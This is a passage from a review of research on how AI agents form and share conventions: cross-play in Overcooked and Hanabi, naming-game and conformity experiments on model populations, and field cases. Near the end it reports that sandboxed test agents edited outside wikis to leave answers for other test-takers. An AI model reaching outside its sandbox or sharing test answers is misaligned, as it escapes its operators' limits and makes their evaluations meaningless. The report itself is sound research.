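The two test-time layouts are the most surprising, because the cooks have to agree on signals while they play. One program by Claude Fable 5.1 assigns probabilities to 17 possible meanings of its partner's position and direction, including that they mean nothing, and updates them after deliveries. One program by GPT-6 Astra records which ingredient the cook added after each signal and reuses the signals that worked.

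When both agents adapt, they can end up waiting for each other or switching forever, like the two copiers in the left-or-right game. Some of the programs guard against this. For example, another program by Claude Fable 5.1 tries a different signal if the cook leaves the pot empty for 20 steps, but switches at most four times in a game.

Programs still sometimes score lower with partners from other runs than with their own copies. In Test-Time Wide, Claude Opus 5's programs averaged 209 with their own copies and 120 with programs from its other runs. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, averaged only 8 and 4 in the two test-time layouts.

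GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0 in the nine-card version of Yokai, where Other-Play had scored 4.8 in cross-play. Both averaged 8.0 in the sixteen-card version, which plain self-play agents had failed to learn at all.

Programs written by different companies' models were also compatible. In every Overcooked V2 layout and Yokai version that Chirra and colleagues tested, pairs of different models scored higher than the best published cross-play results for earlier methods, which came from pairing agents trained by the same method. Pairs of the most capable models usually did best, and GPT-6 Astra paired with Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest. This is the strongest evidence so far that agents from separate companies can coordinate without having trained together. But one team wrote all the instructions, which told every agent it would have to work with unfamiliar partners.

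### Human conventions in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents a written guide to the beginner level of the H-group conventions, the human conventions that the Will-Hanabi bot follows. The table shows scores out of 25 with that bot and with the bots trained on human games.

| Model | Will-Hanabi bot, no guide | Will-Hanabi bot, with guide | Human-game bots, no guide | Human-game bots, with guide |
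|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |

With the guide, the best agents playing with the Will-Hanabi bot scored close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. None of the trained agents described earlier averaged as much as 6 with this bot. A written convention can therefore produce coordination that training across seeds did not, as long as both sides follow the same convention. With the bots trained on human games, the guide made little difference and slightly lowered two of the four scores.

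Following a guide also takes skill. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 13.19 in cross-play without the guide and 0.93 with it.

Without a guide, programs from the four models in the table averaged between 18.7 and 19.5 when paired with programs from other runs of the same model, well below the 24.43 of high-entropy self-play agents. Chirra and colleagues combined the two approaches, using high-entropy self-play to train a neural network to play well and a written guide to determine which equilibrium it reached. During training, they penalized the network for departing from the moves that a guided program would choose. Networks trained with GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 24.14 in cross-play, 21.75 with the bots trained on human games and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot.

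### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the explanation is that Chirra and colleagues used newer models. They also tried the earlier study's procedure, in which a model writes its program in a single response, and GPT-6 Astra's programs beat the best reinforcement learning method in nine of ten test games.

Repeated revision also helped. Across three models and ten games, revised programs had higher cross-play scores than single-response programs in 25 of 30 comparisons. In Demo Cook Wide, revision raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 76 to 162 and GPT-6 Astra's from 186 to 211. The coding tools alone didn't consistently help, since the first program an agent submitted for testing usually did worse than the single-response program.

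Newer models aren't reliably better when they choose moves directly. Hayler and colleagues measured how often three of them revealed the animal as Alice in Cat and Dog, with different amounts of reasoning:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2, which did so about 75% of the time. Reasoning longer helped these three models but lowered the scores of the smaller GPT-5 mini, which became more likely to assume a shared convention that didn't exist.

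GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between 129 and 202 in cross-play when it wrote programs for Overcooked V2. The same model can thus coordinate badly when it answers directly but well when it has time to write and test a program. It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from revision and how much from the games, because neither study used Cat and Dog to test coding agents that revise their work.

The instructions may also matter. Both studies told agents to aim for high cross-play scores, but Chirra and colleagues also warned theirs against private conventions, and that warning closely resembles the handwritten coordination text. In effect, all their agents received the kind of shared principle that Hayler and colleagues recommend.

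### What the developer asks for

Chirra and colleagues tested the effect of the objective by giving the same models different instructions in the six Overcooked V2 layouts, with the same coding tools and time limit. In one condition, the agent had to maximize its self-play score, and the researchers kept the program that scored highest. In the other, the agent had to write a program that would play well with independently written partners, and it chose its final program itself.

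When the goal was self-play, more capable models got higher self-play scores but also had a larger gap between their self-play and cross-play scores. More capable models got higher cross-play scores when the goal was to work well with unfamiliar partners. Greater capability therefore made agents better at the kind of coordination the developer asked for, but didn't make them more compatible by default.

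Companies have good reasons to optimize for self-play. A company may sell a system in which many copies of its model divide up a task, and private conventions can make such a team faster. If the company measures only that team's performance, each stronger model might work better with its own copies while the gap between self-play and play with other companies' agents grows. In these experiments, changing the instructions was enough to make the programs much more compatible, but someone had to know the programs would be working with unfamiliar agents.

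### What the models already knew

The coding agents may have read about these games during pretraining, while the self-play agents started with no prior knowledge. To check, Chirra and colleagues quizzed four models on the six Overcooked V2 layouts. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 could name all six, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol could name none, and no model could reproduce a layout exactly.

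GPT-6 Astra still beat every earlier method in all six layouts, so memorized solutions are unlikely to explain its scores. The researchers also built two new layouts, where plain self-play agents averaged 31 and 36 in cross-play, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 69 and 73, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 66 and 77. The two models' similar scores on these layouts suggest that both have some general skill. The researchers report Claude Opus 5.5's scores only for the new layouts, so we can't check whether it had a clearer advantage on the original ones, as it should have if knowledge of the benchmark had been decisive.

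Prior knowledge probably mattered more in Hanabi. The four models earned 83% to 89% of the points on questions about the H-group conventions, and 42% to 75% when they had to apply the conventions to examples. This knowledge may be why agents without the guide did better with the Will-Hanabi bot than self-play agents had. Relying on it is fair if the aim is to work with people, who also rely on what they have read and learned. But it means the results may not carry over to a new kind of task that nobody has written about.

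### Teams that mix models

Programs commit to a strategy before the game starts, whereas agents in a mixed team may choose each move as they go. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested such a team in Hanabi, with each agent keeping its own notes on what every player knew. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. A team with one Grok 3 Mini agent and the rest o4-mini scored between the two. In five-player games, where Grok 3 Mini took one turn in five, it raised the score by about 1.7 points.

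This differs from the results for self-play agents, whose scores can collapse when they play with agents they didn't train with. But Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pair of models and call the evidence preliminary. Both models were also fairly weak players, so they may have had few private conventions that could conflict. The scores also aren't comparable with those of the coding agents, because teams that lost all their lives kept their points instead of scoring zero.

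Agents that can talk to each other could agree on conventions before their differences cause trouble. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, most of them from 2025, on a maze that two agents had to solve through conversation. Each agent saw a 6 × 6 map with about half of the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could discuss it however they liked for up to 50 turns, but had to agree on every move. A pair that reached the goal scored 1, and any other pair scored the fraction of the shortest route it had covered.

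Almost every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than when working alone with both maps. Some failures came from conflicting conventions. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row and then column, while the other read them as column and then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same under either reading, so the agents had no reason to notice the mismatch until they disagreed about a wall.

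Pairs from different companies didn't always do worse than pairs from one. The model that spoke first made a large difference:

| First speaker | Second speaker | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 |
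| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 |

Two weak models from different companies, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored 0.28 or 0.32 together, depending on which one started. With their own copies, they scored 0.39 and 0.36, respectively. Those differences are small given the number of games. In a larger analysis that controlled for model strength, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of one model than between different models. Copies disagreed about the same kinds of things as different models did.

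The order matters because the second speaker tends to copy the first. When o3 started, it laid out its whole map, stated which corner it counted from and asked about particular hidden squares. When GPT-4.1-mini started with a vague suggestion to move right, o3 partly adopted that style and planned only a step or two ahead. Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini finish the conversation, and the score rose substantially. o3 helped less the longer the two weaker agents had talked before it joined.

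## Experiments on populations of language models

The Hanabi teams and maze partners in the last section formed groups of at most five agents. In a larger group, each agent interacts with a series of partners and applies what it learned from earlier ones, so a convention can spread to agents that never met the one that started it. Researchers usually study this with the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a name and every name is equally good. They can repeat the game with the same model to see how much the outcome depends on chance, and with another model to see whether both end up with the same convention.

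### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with 24 copies of one language model. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters as a name. Both get 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Before choosing, an agent reads a record of its last five meetings, including both agents' choices and its own points. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention the rest of the group. The program also shuffles the list of letters every time, so agents can't agree by taking the first one.

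Universal use of any one of the ten letters is an equilibrium, and all ten have the same payoff.

Most early meetings fail, but then one letter spreads through the group. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds, each with as many meetings as there are agents. Groups of Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents needed about as many rounds as groups of 24.

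Some letters won much more often than others, which chance alone would not explain, and the favorites differed between models. Single agents' preferences explain part of this pattern. When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A because single agents already preferred it before any interaction. But groups also favored particular letters when single agents had no measurable preference, an effect Ashery and colleagues call collective bias.

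### A preference that appears at the third meeting

In the clearest example, agents chose between only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M.

Ashery and colleagues measured what an agent does after each possible first meeting. At the second meeting, agents that had matched their first partner repeated their letter 99.4% of the time, and agents that had not matched switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time. Averaged over the four possible first meetings, agents still chose M 48.7% of the time, so they had no preference yet.

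These agents behave almost exactly like the copiers in the left-or-right game. In a group of perfect copiers, each failed meeting would swap the two agents' letters, so the number of agents about to say M would never change. The outcome therefore depends on when agents fail to copy.

The table shows the probability that an agent says M at its third meeting. The two histories in each row are the same except that Q and M are swapped.

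| First two meetings | Says M | Same history, letters swapped | Says M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said Q, heard M; then said M, heard Q | 54.9% | Said M, heard Q; then said Q, heard M | 84.8% |
| Said Q, heard M; then both said M | 100% | Said M, heard Q; then both said Q | 0.4% |
| Both said Q; then said Q, heard M | 93.6% | Both said M; then said M, heard Q | 15.9% |
| Both said M twice | 99.9% | Both said Q twice | 1.1% |

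If the agent treated the letters alike, the two percentages in each row would add up to 100, but in the first row they add up to almost 140. After two failures, an agent copied its partner 85% of the time if the partner had just said M, but only 45% of the time if the partner had said Q. The percentages in the table average 56.3% over all eight histories, and nearly four fifths of the excess over 50% comes from the first row.

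From then on, agents hear M slightly more often, so more of them match on M and repeat it. A test of single agents with empty memories would have shown no sign of this preference. A version of Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning also developed a preference between two random strings by the second meeting, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to be the cause.

### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues then filled every agent's memory with one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always say the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to switch the whole group to that letter.

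| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups of all four models favor the letter M, and for three of the models, M is harder to overturn than Q. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, so universal use of Q isn't stable for them.

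The often-quoted range of 2% to 67% for minority takeovers mixes different conditions, and its upper end is a majority of the group. The 2% comes from only three runs with a group of 48 and a memory of three meetings, while the other models were tested in ten runs with groups of 24 and a memory of five. For those models, the minority had to succeed within 30 rounds, so a slower takeover counted as a failure.

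All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the experiment with twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Ten of them formed conventions. Of the nine tested with committed minorities, two tipped at 20%, five tipped at 30% or 40%, and two did not tip even at 40%, the largest minority tested.

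Bin Tareaf points out that none of these thresholds falls in the range of 21% to 25% found in an experiment with people. This means little for the two models that tipped at 20%, because 20% of a group of 24 is just under five agents and 25% is six.

The same study shows that details of the set-up can easily distort the results. At first, all the agents saw the ten names in the same order, and five models agreed on the first name on the list from the first meeting. When each agent got its own order, these models took 75 to 129 meetings to form a convention instead of 50, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. They usually settled on the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its place in the list. For another model, Phi-3, presenting the agents' background description as a table instead of a sentence stopped conventions from forming.

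Bin Tareaf also discusses the objection that the models may only be reproducing naming-game experiments they have read about. Recalling those experiments might explain why agents try to match each other. It is a less plausible explanation for which of two random strings they favor, and Ashery and colleagues found collective bias with random strings too.

### Larger groups, fewer outcomes

Running a language model for every meeting is too slow for groups of thousands, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded each model's policy once. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can be in 1,365 memory states. For each state, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt and recorded the probability of each word. Simulated agents then chose words according to these probabilities. The results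 agreed closely with those from live models where the researchers compared the two.

The experiments covered eleven pairs of words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. As groups grew, runs settled on one word of each pair more often. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and then 1.00 as the group size increased. Above a threshold size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. That threshold depended on the model and the words, and ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

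A simplified calculation shows why group size matters. Suppose each agent picks its first word by coin toss, and the group later settles on the favored word unless fewer than 45% of agents start with it. The share starting with the favored word falls below 45% by chance about 27% of the time in a group of 24, about 5% of the time in a group of 240, and less than once in a million trials in a group of 2,400.

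For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation that leaves chance out:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of agents in memory state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term represents agents leaving state k, and the double sum represents those arriving from all possible meetings. The starting shares determine all later shares.

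Results from small tests may not hold for large groups. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The pair "her" and "his" is the most relevant to agents from different developers. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between the two words, slight or none, but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his". Large enough groups of any one model would settle on the same word every time. As with the Cat and Dog programs, a developer that tested only its own model would not find out that another company's agents had adopted the other word.

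Large groups don't always agree on a convention. With Llama 3.1 agents, they never settled on either "less" or "more", because neither convention was stable. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the same recorded policies on networks where agents meet only their neighbors. It has a separate category for word pairs where the population still uses both words after as many as 100,000 rounds.

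### When two outcomes are both stable

Flint and colleagues always started their agents with empty memories, but they also calculated what would happen if a few agents deviated in a group that already agreed on a word. For every word pair, GPT-4o groups would return to the word they had been using. A large GPT-4o group that starts with empty memories always settles on "African", but one that already used "White" would keep it. A Llama 3.1 group would not keep "White", which is unstable for that model. Both "her" and "his" are stable for all four models.

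De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied the effect of the starting state directly. They assigned each of 50 copies of a model one of two opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs". At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of the others' opinions and stated which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory and received no payoffs, so the outcomes aren't equilibria in the sense used here, but they can still be stable.

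The researchers measured the balance of opinion as m, which runs from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to 1 when everyone holds the first. For nearly all combinations of nine models and 100 opinion pairs, one formula fitted the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion:

P(m) = (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])/2.

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own bias. If β is 0, agents choose at random. If h is positive, they lean towards the first opinion even when the group is evenly split.

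A large group stops changing when the opinions agents choose match the opinions they see, so m = tanh[β(m + h)]. This equation has two stable solutions if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

When β is 2, the limit on h is about 0.27. At an h of 0.1, the group moves to about 99% support for the first opinion if more than about 40% of agents start with it. If fewer do, support falls to about 3%. At an h of 0.3, the second stable state disappears, and every large group ends up with the first opinion.

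In Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition. The figure was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30% for GPT-5 mini. These are small versions of Gemini and ChatGPT, and De Marzo and colleagues tested them with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. Rewording the prompt could move a pair across the boundary, so the percentages are specific to this set-up.

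The simulations mostly behaved as the formula predicts. Gemma groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to "gender self-identification". When 70% started with "biological sex classification", some runs ended at each opinion. When 90% did, nearly all runs ended at "biological sex classification". With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups ended at "renewable energy" from every starting split.

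In three model families, the larger model usually had a higher β than the smaller one. Larger groups also tended to have the same or a higher β and a smaller bias. Stronger models and bigger groups may therefore be more likely to keep whatever opinion they start with, though this trend comes from a few models and may not hold for others.

### What remains after temporary agents leave

A population shows hysteresis if its state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. De Marzo and colleagues tested for this by adding agents that never change their opinion and then removing them.

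In one test, 35 committed agents joined a group of 50 Gemma agents that favored "gender self-identification". The group switched to the other opinion and kept it after the 35 had left. In another test, 225 committed agents pushed a group away from "renewable energy", but the group returned to its old opinion after they left. The formula predicts this difference because only the first pair of opinions has two stable states.

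The same theory can be used to calculate how many temporary committed agents are needed to move a group from one opinion to the other. With β at 2 and h at 0.1, moving a group of 50 from the first opinion to the second takes about 15 committed agents, and moving it back takes only 6. If 10 agents committed to the second opinion are present, the other 50 may mostly support the first opinion or nearly all support the second, depending on what happened earlier. The agents don't remember these earlier events, which affect them only through the list of opinions that each agent reads.

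The researchers also raised and lowered the number of committed agents in small steps and found that the group switched at different points on the way up and on the way down. They allowed only 50 updates after each change, apparently about one per agent, and a slow response can look like hysteresis. This evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence from groups that stayed switched after the committed agents left.

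### Reruns and restarts

Flint and colleagues found that outcomes become predictable as groups grow, while De Marzo and colleagues found that groups of the same model can end up with opposite opinions. These results are compatible because a larger group averages out random events but still depends on its starting state. A large group that starts on the other side of the boundary reliably reaches the other outcome. As in the stag hunt, a large group is also very unlikely to leave an old convention by chance.

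History also matters when two groups of the same model merge, one settled on the first opinion and the other on the second. With β again at 2 and h at 0.1, merging groups of equal size gives a starting support of about 51% for the first opinion. This is above the 40% boundary, so the merged group settles on the first opinion. If the second group is twice as large as the first, support starts at about 35% and the merged group settles on the second opinion.

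Anagnou and Salge propose a test for whether a shared behavior is one of several reachable outcomes. Researchers run the system many times under similar conditions and check whether it settles on different behaviors. An alternative doesn't count if the group never reaches it from similar starts, even if it would be stable once the group was placed in it.

The conventions in Ashery and colleagues' ten-letter game pass this test, but only weakly, because some letters are strong favorites. Flint and colleagues' large groups fail it, even where the other word is stable. Anagnou and Salge conclude that whether this kind of convention passes depends on group size, the model and the available words.

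The test is useful for separating real alternatives from theoretical ones, but its result depends on what counts as a similar start. Evenly split Gemma groups fail because they always reached the same opinion, while groups that started with 70% holding the opposite opinion pass because some reached one opinion and some the other. Failing the test also doesn't make agents compatible with those of another developer. Given "her" and "his", large groups of GPT-4o always settle on one word and large groups of QwQ-32B always settle on the other, so both would fail.

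### Populations that mix models

Every population described so far in this section consists of copies of one model. This is still the usual design, and *Indirect tipping* (2026), a study of committed minorities published in September, also tested four models in separate populations. Few experiments mix models. Lee mixed them in pricing markets, but each market had only four sellers.

The main exception for naming games is *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), which put eight agents of each of three models into a group of 24. Each model was assigned a meaningless five-letter label, such as "fmhja", and each agent's memory was filled with 20 copies of its model's label. The three sets of agents therefore began with different conventions, much as if they had formed them separately. At each meeting, one agent said a label and the other added it to its memory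 in place of the oldest entry. Agents got no points, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree.

The researchers ran 108 trials for each of seven model families, and every group contained a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. In the three open-weight families, 323 of 324 trials ended in agreement on a single label. In all seven families, the large model's label won most often, followed by the medium model's and then the small model's. With Gemma 4, the large model's label won 78% of trials.

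Groups with 12 agents from each of two models gave similar results over 48 trials per pair:

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger model's label won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% |

The labels mean nothing, so the stronger model can't have won by knowing a better answer. Minegishi and colleagues explain the result by how strongly each model favors the majority in its own memory. With two labels, if a share m of an agent's memory holds one label, the agent says that label with probability

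m + w·m(1 − m)(2m − 1),

where w is a number fitted for each model. If w is 0, the agent says each label as often as it remembers it.

When an agent's memory is 70% its own label and 30% another, the largest Qwen 3.5 model (w = 2.91) says its own label about 94% of the time, while the smallest (w = 0.22) does so about 72% of the time. Other labels enter both agents' memories, but the larger model keeps repeating its own for longer, which gradually changes what the other agents remember.

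De Marzo and colleagues also found that larger models usually follow the majority more closely. In this game, that makes them more influential, because the majority they follow is the one in their own memory, which starts out full of their own label.

The explanation is limited because the researchers estimated w from the same trials whose results it is meant to explain. For models available only through a company's online service, the method also couldn't distinguish the large model from the medium one. The explanation fits poorly when the smallest model's label wins, which happened in 7% to 9% of trials in the open-weight families. Once that label has spread, the larger models start repeating it too.

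These groups mixed models of different strength from one developer. Minegishi and colleagues report only one population that mixed families, with three models of similar size: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, and the researchers conclude that no model clearly dominated. Gemma comes from Google and both Qwen models come from Alibaba, so this population includes only two developers.

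That population settled on shared labels, even though its members started with three different ones. This is encouraging for agents that keep adapting after they meet, provided that any agent can meet any other and none prefers a particular label. But a developer in this position could not have predicted whether its agents would keep their own convention or adopt another company's, because the three conventions were about equally likely to prevail.

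## Deployed agents: what has been observed and what can be predicted

Few laboratory populations mix models from different developers, but agents from different developers already interact on public roads and on the internet. A field case is evidence of path dependence only if the agents could have settled on a different outcome and earlier events, rather than the agents' design, determined which one they reached. The second condition is hard to check because nobody can rerun a city or a market with different early events.

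### Driverless cars that block each other

In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed a stand-off between a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and an Amazon Zoox. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) calls it the first three-way stand-off on film, after earlier "duels" between two cars. A Chinese news report (凤凰网, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*, 2026) adds that the street was narrow, with parked cars on both sides. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up and returned. The three companies' cars cannot communicate with one another.

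This situation has several equilibria. If one car waits and the other goes, neither gains by changing its choice alone, and the same is true with the roles reversed. Two companies' cars could therefore have learned incompatible rules about who gives way. But the video shows only that the cars got stuck, which can happen for other reasons.

Cars from a single company get stuck too. Hayler and colleagues cite a video from July 2024 in which two Waymos fail to coordinate. In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco, according to KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). However, two of them appeared to have hit each other, which might be why they stopped. If cars with the same software can fail to coordinate, a stand-off between cars from different companies needn't be caused by different conventions.

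Another Austin case is even weaker evidence. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports a passenger's account of a Waymo that turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab, while a second Waymo waited behind the Cybercab. Traffic law already determined which lane each car should use, so this was a driving error.

These videos also can't be used to estimate how often cars fail to coordinate, because people film stand-offs and not the meetings that go smoothly. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page lists six operators, which makes 15 possible pairs of companies, although only Tesla, Waymo and Zoox have moved beyond testing and mapping. The Cybercab had been open to the public there for about seven weeks when the three-way video appeared. The companies' driving logs could be used for a cross-play test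 on real roads, by checking whether a Waymo has more trouble on narrow streets with a Zoox than with another Waymo.

### Pricing software at German fuel stations

The evidence on prices is much better. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing behavior. Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for instance because they already planned to raise prices. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since headquarters is less likely to be reacting to conditions at one station.

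Assad and colleagues reported in a December 2020 version of their working paper that margins rose after gas stations adopted pricing algorithms, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, the working paper found no change in margins when one station adopted and a 28% increase when both did.

If the software had only become better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained as well. The results look more like those of the simulated sellers that learned to keep prices high together, and a repeated pricing game can have both low-price and high-price equilibria. But vendors could also have designed their software to follow a rival's price upwards, in which case the outcome would not come from learning. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition."

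The study compares markets by how many stations adopted the software. This is good evidence that the software's effect depends on the competitor's software, but it doesn't show that the outcome depended on history. To find path dependence, you would need similar pairs of stations that ran the same software but ended up with different margins because of early price moves.

### Agents that copied what they found on a wiki

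The strongest field evidence for the influence of history comes from agents that all belonged to one company. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on timed series of questions about public statistics. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and kept nothing it learned after the test. The agents found they could edit a few small German wikis from inside the sandbox, and left questions and answers there for others taking the same test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyzes 5,929 of these edits, made under 1,201 usernames.

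They tracked 17 choices between two ways of writing the same thing. For example, agents called the fourth round of a test either "R4" or "#4". Either works if readers understand it, so different pages could settle on different forms. The probability that an agent used form A was close to

P(A | ρ) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ,

where ρ is form A's share of the uses already on the page. The number μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A when the page shows only B, and μ_B is the chance of the reverse. For terms invented on the wiki, such as "R4", the two chances add up to about 0.09. For typographic habits, such as writing "CONFIRMED" in capitals, they add up to 0.28.

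If every later use on a page follows this formula, then after ten uses the average share of "R4" is 84 percentage points higher when the first writer used "R4" than when the first writer used "#4". For typographic habits, the difference is 57 points. The difference shrinks as a page grows, because agents sometimes write what they would have written anyway. In the long run, the average share is therefore the same whichever form came first, unlike in the conformity experiments, where a group could stay at either of two opinions. But agents typically stopped editing a page about an hour after it began, well before the first writer's influence could disappear.

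Pages on the wikis became fairly consistent internally but differed from one another. When the majority form on a page conflicted with the majority form in recent uses elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time. However, the server logs don't record what each agent read, and agents on the same page were often working on the same task, which may have made their writing similar even if the page didn't influence them.

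All these agents came from one company, so differences between companies can't explain the patchwork, and the case can't show how agents from different companies would affect each other. If another company's agents copied as readily, each page would probably keep the form used by whichever company's agents reached it first.

Some shared habits form without such a history. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes teams of agents that posted to a forum while they worked on research problems. Teams built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and teams built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran separately, but both labeled their posts with words in capitals from early on. Seven of the ten most common labels were the same for both models, including "WIN", "FAIL" and "CORRECTION". The two models probably learned these habits from similar text. The labels are ordinary English words,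 so the result doesn't show that the models would also agree on an arbitrary code.

### Forums and marketplaces with many developers' agents

Moltbook is a social network, similar to Reddit, where people run AI agents built on various models. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed it for 100 days and compared the vocabularies of 42 of its forums. The average difference between two forums rose from 0.39 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means that they use each word equally often.

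The differences in language between forums seem to come mostly from how people had configured the agents and from which agents stayed, rather than from communities forming their own conventions. Agents that stayed for a long time didn't become more alike in their language. New agents tended to join forums whose language already resembled theirs, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. The forums also cover different topics, which call for different words.

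*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion from one month of data on 148,000 agents. It reports that agents converged on the norms of their communities and enforced them. The two studies measured different things over different periods, so both could be right. An agent may follow a forum's rules for posts without changing its general vocabulary.

Neither result tells us much about interactions between developers, because outsiders can't see which model an agent uses. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) checked the profiles of 230 Moltbook accounts and found that only eight named a model. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) also had no data on models or instructions, and warns that some of its results may mix the behavior of agents with that of the people who run them.

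*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) avoided this problem by putting thirteen of its own agents on Moltbook, with different models, personalities and operating rules. It concludes that personality and operating rules affected which forums an agent joined much more than the model did. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the finding that the standard agent posted in eight forums, while the agents that used Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4 stayed in one. With so few agents, the effect of a model is difficult to separate from chance.

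Online marketplaces should be a better source, since agents there have something to gain or lose, but counts of registrations and payments don't show which equilibrium the agents reached, or even that agents from two developers met. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 registered agent identities on public blockchains, and 11.64 million payments in 30 days through x402, a system for automatic payments. But *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that an interested party can produce such payments almost for free, and that the blockchain doesn't record who controls them, so one operator may be paying itself.

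### What a forecaster would need

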